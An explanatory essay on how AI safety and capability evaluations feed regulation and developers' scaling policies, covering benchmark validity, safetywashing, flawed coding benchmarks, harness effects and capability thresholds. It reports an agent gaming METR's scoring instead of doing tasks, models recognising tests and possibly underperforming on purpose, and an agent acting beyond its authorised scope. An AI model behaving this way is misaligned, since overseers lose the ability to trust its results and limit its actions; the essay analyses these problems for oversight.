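Providers of models with systemic risk can follow the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they have met their duty to evaluate those models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on its safety and security chapter. According to CSET, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. The Code's third draft listed benchmarks alongside other methods, such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Here, a benchmark score is one piece of evidence about a particular risk, such as help with cyberattacks.

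Governments also run their own tests. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing language models. It includes tests of a model's hacking skill and safeguards. An Inspect score shows how a model did on one test under particular settings, and whoever reads it has to decide what it means for safety.

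Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found that no standards existed for the quality of model evaluations, even though the EU already required such evaluations for models with systemic risk. They proposed four criteria, including internal validity (accuracy within the test setting), external validity (whether the result holds outside it) and reproducibility.

### From a test item to a policy claim

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is named for. A mathematics exam made up of long word problems has poor construct validity for students who are still learning the language, because it partly measures their reading.

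TruthfulQA, a popular benchmark, has 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions from a model. Suppose one of them asks whether people use only a tenth of their brains, and a model correctly answers no. It takes five inferences to get from that answer to a claim about public safety.

| Evidence | Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers one question correctly | It does not share that misconception | It did not guess, or see the answer in training |
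| It answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly | It seldom repeats misconceptions | The answer key is right and the questions are a fair sample |
| It seldom repeats misconceptions | It is truthful | A model that knows the facts will also state them when it has a reason not to |
| It is truthful in the test | It is truthful in use | Real users, tools and settings resemble the test, and the model behaves the same when it recognises a test |
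| It is truthful in use | It poses little systemic risk | The danger comes from falsehoods |

Construct validity mainly concerns the third inference. The fifth inference fails outright for some risks, because a truthful answer about how to make a nerve agent is more dangerous than a false one.

### The safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked statistically whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. A benchmark that does should rank models differently from tests of knowledge and reasoning.

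They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including exams in mathematics and medicine, and rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model, and PC1 is the list of weights, then

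capabilities score of model i = (B · PC1)ᵢ.

This one number accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among the chat models. It was −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 4.58 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

Next, they rescored safety benchmarks where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capabilities score. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100 per cent if two rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

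For comparison, the 12 general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college-admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 per cent as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (per cent) | Correlation with compute (per cent) |
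|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| ANLI | Answers questions chosen to fool earlier models | 81.5 | 86.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the sort people prefer | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1 | 61.5 |
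| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4 | −15.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |

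About half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked general ability. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and more capable models know more. The sycophancy test measures what a model does, and more capable models did worse on it. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge may be more likely to track general ability than tests of behaviour, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

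Their clearest example involves calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The usual Brier score (lower is better) adds two things together. If a model says it is c sure of its answers and is right a fraction p of the time,

Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model that is right 95 per cent of the time but says it is 85 per cent sure gets 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575, a far better score, even though it is less well calibrated. Across the language models in the study, Brier scores had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy. A measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 20.1 per cent, so a test can avoid most of the overlap.

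### What a high correlation means for a rule

If a safety score rises with general ability, a company can raise it by training a larger model for purely commercial reasons and then report the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. It can happen even when a benchmark's creators try to prevent it. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes unambiguous questions that its creators meant only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Scores on the unambiguous questions have a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety result.

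Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, greater capability is a reason to treat a model as riskier, but it also raises scores on safety benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and ETHICS. After the same improvement, a provider could cite scores to argue that a model had become safer, while the Commission could cite scores to argue that it had become more dangerous. Both could be right, because the improvement that makes a model more accurate also gives it more knowledge useful for weapons.

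The main reply is that a test whose scores correlate with capability may still measure something that matters. Heavy cars generally protect their occupants better in a crash, whatever the manufacturer's reason for making them heavy. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug is likewise better off with an accurate answer, whether it came from safety research or a bigger training run. Ren and colleagues accept part of this. If a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores rise with capability, they expect future models to improve on it anyway and advise researchers to work on other problems.

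Their objection is therefore strong against a company that claims credit for safety work, but weaker against a rule that sets a minimum score, since such a rule concerns only the level a model has reached. A regulator that relied on a minimum TruthfulQA score would still miss a danger, because the models that pass most easily also tend to know the most about weapons. Similarly, a crash test that measures only how well a car protects its occupants would miss the greater danger that heavy cars pose to the people they hit.

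Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with capability does not make a safety test good. Scores from a coin toss would have almost no correlation with capability, but they would not measure safety.

The result for WMDP, the test of weapons knowledge, gives some support to compute thresholds. The rank correlation between models' training compute and their biological weapons knowledge had a magnitude of 91.1 per cent, whereas Erben and colleagues found that compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Much of the difference is probably due to the sample, because Ren and colleagues compared very small models with large ones, and most abilities grow over such a range. Their sample also predates reasoning models, so the result is of little use for ranking the leading models of 2026.

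More recent work has built on the method and on the wider criticism. A companion study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using principal component analysis to identify high-impact capabilities under the Act. If the Commission adopted this approach, officials could easily check whether a safety score adds anything to the capability measure they already have. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) addresses more broadly how to design sound safety benchmarks. The European Commission reported in September 2025 that Joint Research Centre researchers had reviewed about 110 studies of shortcomings in AI benchmarking.

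### The Joint Research Centre's study of safety benchmarks

Vanschoren's 2025 study, written for the same collection, reviews existing benchmarks and proposes a way to use them. It includes no new tests and does not represent the Commission's position.

He argues that capability scores alone can miss a moderately capable model that readily helps with cyberattacks, and that safety benchmarks could catch it by testing for harmful behaviour directly. AILuminate, for example, tests how well a model resists harmful requests in 12 categories. Its developer, the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps some of the prompts private to make gaming harder. Many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time, so even a fixed test can find real problems.

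But Vanschoren also finds the field immature. Tests of cyberattack skills are fairly well developed, while tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. One survey he cites covers 144 safety evaluations, many of which address only a narrow issue or use AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

Some of his examples have the problem that Ren and colleagues identified. He lists TruthfulQA among the tests relevant to manipulation, although its scores closely track general ability. For loss of control, he cites the research organisation METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete half the time. This also measures capability, and an agent that can work alone for a day may still follow every instruction.

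Vanschoren recommends that the Commission consider both general capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies when it classifies a model. He also wants public incentives for better safety benchmarks, standard procedures for running them, and an expert group to keep them up to date, probably with a review every six months.

He also recommends testing in two tiers to save money. Every general-purpose model would undergo a cheap capability test and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, raised a red flag or were meant for high-risk uses would undergo the expensive tests. The first tier doesn't check for help with biological weapons, so it could miss the case he worries about most, a model of middling ability that is unusually helpful with them. Such a model might never reach the test that would expose the risk.

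### Flawed questions and leaked answers

The best-documented benchmark failures come from tests of programming skill. These tests measure capability, not safety, but any rule that cites a score depends on the same testing steps.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after three experts independently checked each problem. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts.

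OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it audited. Some hidden tests rejected correct code for not using a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. About 82 problems were flawed, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score about 84 per cent. The real share of flawed problems could be higher, since OpenAI audited only those that o3 had trouble with and would have missed tests that were too easy to pass.

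OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. It used GPT-5 to probe three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the task and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail of the software's release notes from its training data.

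The flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 85 per cent, a very capable model that had never seen the answers could hardly reach that score, while a weaker one that had memorised some of them might. The benchmark was also close to saturation, the point at which the best models score so near the maximum that differences between them no longer mean much.

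OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety used its dashboard to track models' performance on the test, as *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working under a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that is right, the best model must have passed many broken tasks, since solving every sound one would have earned it only about 70 per cent. Some tasks did have tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent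 of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI uses coding benchmark results in its safety decisions, so errors in those benchmarks affect more than marketing. Safety benchmarks are unlikely to be more reliable. Experts missed the flaws in the coding benchmarks even though code either passes a test or fails it, and safety benchmarks have the added difficulty that whether an answer is harmful is often a matter of opinion.

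### Two scores for one model on the same day

Even a sound benchmark can give the same model very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 on the day OpenAI began releasing the model, reported scores of 62.7 per cent with one test set-up and 99.9 per cent with another.

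The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the game record when it gets too long. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at its lowest reasoning setting, far above its best result with the Standard harness, and cost less to run.

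OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it argues that these settings match how people use its products.

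ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the other harness to see what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. Mixing results from the two causes confusion. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this.

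A legal threshold of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered Astra with one harness but not with the other. A rule that cites a score therefore has to specify the harness, the settings, the budget and the set of questions. If a high score is a sign of danger, the rule should use the set-up that brings out the most ability, because a malicious user would look for it too. If a high score is a sign of safety, the rule should use the conditions in which the model behaves worst. A company left to choose would prefer the set-up that brings out the least ability in the first case and the conditions in which the model behaves best in the second.

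### Oversight of the people who measure

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an article by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco in the summer 2026 issue of Issues in Science and Technology, argues that better tests cannot solve these problems on their own. The "measurement trap" is Goodhart's law applied to AI oversight. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran, but training can adapt an AI model to a test without anyone deciding to cheat.

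The article describes benchmarks as inputs to the reward that a model learns to maximise, which overstates how directly this happens. In the SWE-bench case, the answers leaked through public code that developers used for training. But Gasser and colleagues are right that replacing a test that is no longer useful does little about the cause. OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, for example, did not last long.

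One proposal is for regulators, auditors and standards bodies to check routinely whether their metrics still track what they were meant to track. Warning signs include sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the top models, contamination, and scores that improve while real-world results do not. Independent reviewers would assess each metric periodically, and several evaluators with different incentives would run the tests. Regulators would use separate measures for separate concerns instead of one combined score. Every major benchmark would also have a sunset clause, so it would lapse unless someone showed that it still worked.

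This would take a lot of staff and access. The first SWE-bench audit required at least 828 reviews, six for each of the 138 problems, and the reviewers needed records of how models had failed. A developer did that work voluntarily, on a test that ranked its own products. Regulators would also need to monitor how models behave after release to tell whether scores match behavior in real use. A March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Gasser and colleagues cite, found that such monitoring remains underdeveloped.

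Preferring procedures to fixed metrics also has drawbacks. Companies can plan for a published score more easily than for a review panel whose standard of evidence may change. A sunset clause also needs a fallback for the period after a benchmark lapses. If the legal duties lapsed with the benchmark, developers would benefit whenever a test stopped being valid. Under Article 51, the compute presumption would fill this gap because it applies whether or not a valid benchmark exists.

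## Developers' safety policies: capability tests standing for danger

The largest AI developers have also written rules for themselves. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards. The companies began publishing these policies voluntarily, but California now requires large frontier developers to have one.

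A capability threshold ought to be a better proxy for danger than compute or a benchmark score, because it describes what somebody could do with a model. It can cover a small model that is good at designing pathogens and exclude a large, harmless one. But it is hard to find out whether a model has the capability.

### From a harm to a safeguard

A developer picks a harm to prevent, describes an ability that would let somebody cause it, looks for evidence that a model has that ability, and adds safeguards if the model does. Each step after the first relies on a proxy for the one before. The table shows these steps for a biological threshold from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and a cyber threshold from OpenAI's framework.

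| | Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI: Critical level for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A weapon causes catastrophic damage | An attack kills or gravely injures thousands, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Ability | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack when given only a goal |
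| Test | No fixed test; the company argues from whatever evidence it has | No fixed pass mark; the company judges from its own evaluations |
| Safeguard | Filters on dangerous answers, vetting of users who need exemptions, rewards for finding ways round the filters, security against theft | Tighter controls during development, restricted access to the strongest cyber tools after release |

Any of the proxies for biological risk can fail. A would-be attacker may lack materials or patience rather than knowledge, in which case the model's help matters less than the threshold implies. A model that does well on a test may be of little use in a laboratory. A filter may block a student's homework question but miss a well-disguised harmful request.

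Anthropic used to name its tests in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because a predefined test could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Anthropic says in its current policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about its evaluations. This avoids tying the policy to a benchmark that may turn out to be flawed, but outsiders cannot tell before a model appears what result would count as crossing the threshold.

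When evidence has been unclear, developers have treated doubt as enough reason to act. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its stronger biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established this. In August 2026 OpenAI likewise wrote that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, was at the Critical level, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, after more tests. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

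Developers who act on doubt deliberately set a threshold that catches more than the dangerous cases, and honest users bear some of the burden. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and block it, even when the work has nothing to do with security.

The safeguards for a Critical model were also less settled than the threshold. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework did not list them, and required the company to halt further development until it had specified some. In August 2026, while OpenAI was still working out whether Astra had reached the Critical level, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described strengthening its monitoring and containment as urgent work in progress.

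### "Significantly" and "novel"

Anthropic calls its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The table shows CB-1. The policy does not define how much help is significant. Suppose 2 in 100 determined novices could make a weapon with a search engine, and 3 in 100 could with a model's help. The model has raised their success rate by half, or by one percentage point. Whether that is significant depends largely on how many people would try, which nobody knows.

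CB-2, for novel weapons, is more precise. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence now prevents most groups from developing such a weapon. According to the footnotes, there are perhaps hundreds of these experts, the team using the model has millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do with only the best AI models of 2023. If Anthropic instead compared each new model with the last one, every step might look small, and no model would ever cross the threshold.

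The policy doesn't specify how different a weapon must be from known ones to count as novel, or how much of an expert's work a model must do to count as replacing the expert. The second question was central to the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These can both be true, because a model can help a good team a great deal without replacing a specialist the team lacks.

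But Anthropic had revised the threshold two weeks before announcing that Mythos 5 fell short of it, to better track "the threat model of concern". In March 2025 the corresponding threshold had been the ability to "substantially uplift" moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and Mythos 5 would have come much closer to crossing that. The new wording may well better describe what stops people from making such weapons, but the timing of the change makes it hard to have much confidence in the threshold.

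OpenAI's definition of Critical also depends on vague words, including "many", "hardened" and "novel". The definition requires a model to work "without human intervention", while the announcement about Astra says "without a person guiding each step". Someone who checks on an agent twice a day is intervening but not guiding each step. OpenAI was probably putting the definition into plainer language, and it chose the more cautious classification anyway. But a company that wanted a less cautious classification could have used the same vagueness to reach it.

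In early 2025, a model met Google DeepMind's first cyber threshold if it could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack by "an order of magnitude or more" (to a tenth or less). To apply this, the company would have needed to know what such attacks cost with and without the model. In September 2025, it replaced the number with a criterion based on whether the model gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new wording is closer to the threshold's purpose but even harder to test.

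Google DeepMind's separate alert thresholds are more practical. They sit below the main ones to give the company time to prepare. In 2025 the company found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the main one. It thought a revised model might reach the main threshold within months, so it tested more often and brought forward its work on safeguards.

### From written tests to the laboratory

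Results on written biology tests suggest that models became dangerous some time ago. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced by Götting and colleagues in 2025, asks about practical problems that come up in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44 per cent. If these scores reflect the quality of practical advice, anyone with a subscription could get better advice from o3 than from an expert.

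*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial, held in the summer of 2025, of what novices could do with such advice. Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for producing a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group.

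Those percentages represent 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. By the usual approximation, which is rough for such small counts, the true effect of AI could range from a fall of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6. A rise of 6 points would nearly double the novices' success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain each difference.

The trial is good evidence that a high written score does not show that a novice can make a weapon. It is much weaker evidence that the models were harmless, and it doesn't address the skilled teams that CB-2 covers. The models were out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and nobody has published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

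Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, had proposed something like this trial. He pointed out that most evaluations use tasks much easier than causing a catastrophe. A developer can be reassured when a model fails an easy task, but learns little about the real danger when it passes. He recommended "limit evals", the hardest tests a developer could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. These would serve as a backstop and as a standard for designing cheaper tests.

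A limit eval can take months, and developers release models more often than that, so they will mostly have to rely on quicker tests that give warnings too early. Adding safeguards before a danger is confirmed therefore makes sense, provided the safeguards are not very burdensome.

### Cheating and evaluation awareness

Some test results depend heavily on how the evaluator scores them. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task it could complete in half of its attempts. The agent cheated on some tasks by satisfying the scoring without doing the work. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

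If a policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could do a 40-hour week of work by itself, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them under two of the three treatments of cheating. None of the three is simply correct. Counting cheating as success credits the agent with work it did not do, but counting it as failure may hide an ability to do the work honestly. The cheating is also a safety finding, which a single figure for ability conceals. METR did not consider these estimates robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

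Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a more basic problem. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the measured rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent, but a single run does not show how common such awareness is in released models. Researchers usually detect it by reading a model's written reasoning, so they would miss any recognition the model did not write down.

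A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse if a good result would lead to restrictions. Because a model cannot show an ability it lacks, a strong result remains informative, but a weak result becomes less reassuring as models become more aware of being tested. Releasing a model because it failed a test, the most convenient way to use a capability threshold, therefore becomes harder to justify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

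### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research addresses a feedback loop. If AI models speed up the work of building better models, the next models may speed it up further, and safety work may fall behind. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. "Dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold. This means capabilities improve at twice the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

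Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally triple both their compute and their efficiency in a year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in the scale of training. Two such years in one would be worth 9 × 9, or 81 times. More generally, a pace of r times normal gives

yearly gain = 9^r.

Anthropic acknowledges in the policy's changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026 the policy described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress itself. In July it added that AI does not meet the threshold if it merely makes up for a slowdown in other sources of progress.

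In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold. The next month it reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Both statements could be true. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of sequential work and Claude does 26 of those hours' work instantly. The other 74 hours remain, so the project goes only 1.35 times as fast (100/74). To double the pace this way, Claude would have to take on 50 of the hours. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the same logic to programming. If half the work isn't coding and the project needs both kinds, even free and instant code can at most double the output. Experiments also need chips and time to run, which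 limits the gain further.

The pace could also double with Claude leading only 26 per cent of the work. If it helped people do the other 74 hours of a 100-hour project about one and a half times as fast, the project would take 50 hours. This is closer to what METR found in its 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

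The table puts several estimates of the pace in the terms of the policy's example. The estimates measure benchmark scores, not the scale of training, so the last column shows only how far each figure is from the threshold.

| Estimate | Pace compared with normal | Yearly gain in the policy's example |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | At least 27 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | 42 times |
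| METR, November 2026 | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 65 times (27 to 470) |
| The threshold | 2 times | 81 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The result of the same measure can therefore depend on whether it includes a company's unreleased models, which are the ones its researchers use.

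The interval runs from well below the threshold to well above it. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. But its benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

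Staff surveys would have suggested a much larger effect. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it looked as if the company had crossed it, as quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic seems to have later agreed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times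 report that the company had activated part of its policy. It also relays a claim that Anthropic's stock-market filing changed from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it by 10 November. If this second-hand evidence is right, the August verdict held for about three months.

The pace of progress is the better proxy for a runaway feedback loop because it measures what the company is worried about, but it is slow to show a change. Even with a year of scores, METR could not distinguish a pace of 1.5 times from one of 2.8 times. The share of work that Claude leads is easier to track from month to month, and it rose steeply while the evidence about pace was still ambiguous. But it can mislead, since a model might lead a lot of routine work without speeding up the research. A rise in that share would be a good trigger for closer examination and less burdensome precautions, while the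 start of more burdensome ones would depend on the pace. Anthropic's policy says that earlier thresholds of this kind "may be sensible" but does not include any.

If the purpose is to keep people in control of AI research, the share of the work done by models matters more than the pace. A company's staff would understand much less of what they were building if models took over most of the research, even if it went no faster than before.

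### What a model does with its abilities

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, the limits that users or the company set on what an agent may do. If asked to repair one program, an agent with this fault might also alter several others.

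OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of cyber danger in its 2025 framework because it believed its safeguards could contain the risk. It then held back the next version because of a fault in what the model did with its abilities. The framework has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but none of them describes this fault. OpenAI can consider the fault when judging whether its safeguards are good enough, but the fault does not trigger anything by itself. An outsider could not have predicted from a list of dangerous abilities which of the two models would reach the public.

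Anthropic's policy comes closer to covering this kind of problem. One threshold applies to models that the company relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting alone and in secret, so that they could plausibly commit serious sabotage. The threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. The policy addresses whether the model is inclined to commit sabotage later, as part of the safety argument that the developer should make.

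Developers define thresholds by ability because bad behaviour is hard to test for. Evaluation awareness damages tests of behaviour most, since a model that recognises a test only has to behave well until it ends. An agent could also cross a threshold for bad behaviour merely because it was confused and exceeded its instructions. But a policy that tests only ability will miss a model that is no more capable than the last one and much less obedient.

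### Commitments made in advance

The main argument for capability thresholds is that they commit a company to safeguards before it has a finished product and a reason to make excuses. Karnofsky calls these "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place, and will delay the model if necessary. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can agree to such a rule, because the burdensome part applies only if the danger arrives. GPT-6 Astra is the best recent example. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, and when the model reached it, the company slowed the release and restricted the strongest tools.

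A commitment of this kind depends on the policy's text, and Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Revision allowed the company to correct tests and definitions that turned out to be mistaken, and it publishes a list of changes. But version 3.0, of February 2026, changed the commitment. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. In the current version, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

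For automated research, Anthropic's recommendation to developers differs greatly from its own plan. It recommends that developers at this threshold protect their models against even well-resourced attackers, which it expects to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. If Anthropic itself crosses the threshold, it commits to completing ambitious research projects on security, logging and analysing all critical development work, and improving its testing of models and safeguards. It does not commit to a particular level of protection.

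Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stopped alone, it would leave the lead to careless ones. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have all shown that they can contain the risk and it has not. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, describes the change as abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and includes it in a list of the company's failings that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The argument about competitors is serious, but it applies most of the time in a close race, which is when a promise to stop would matter.

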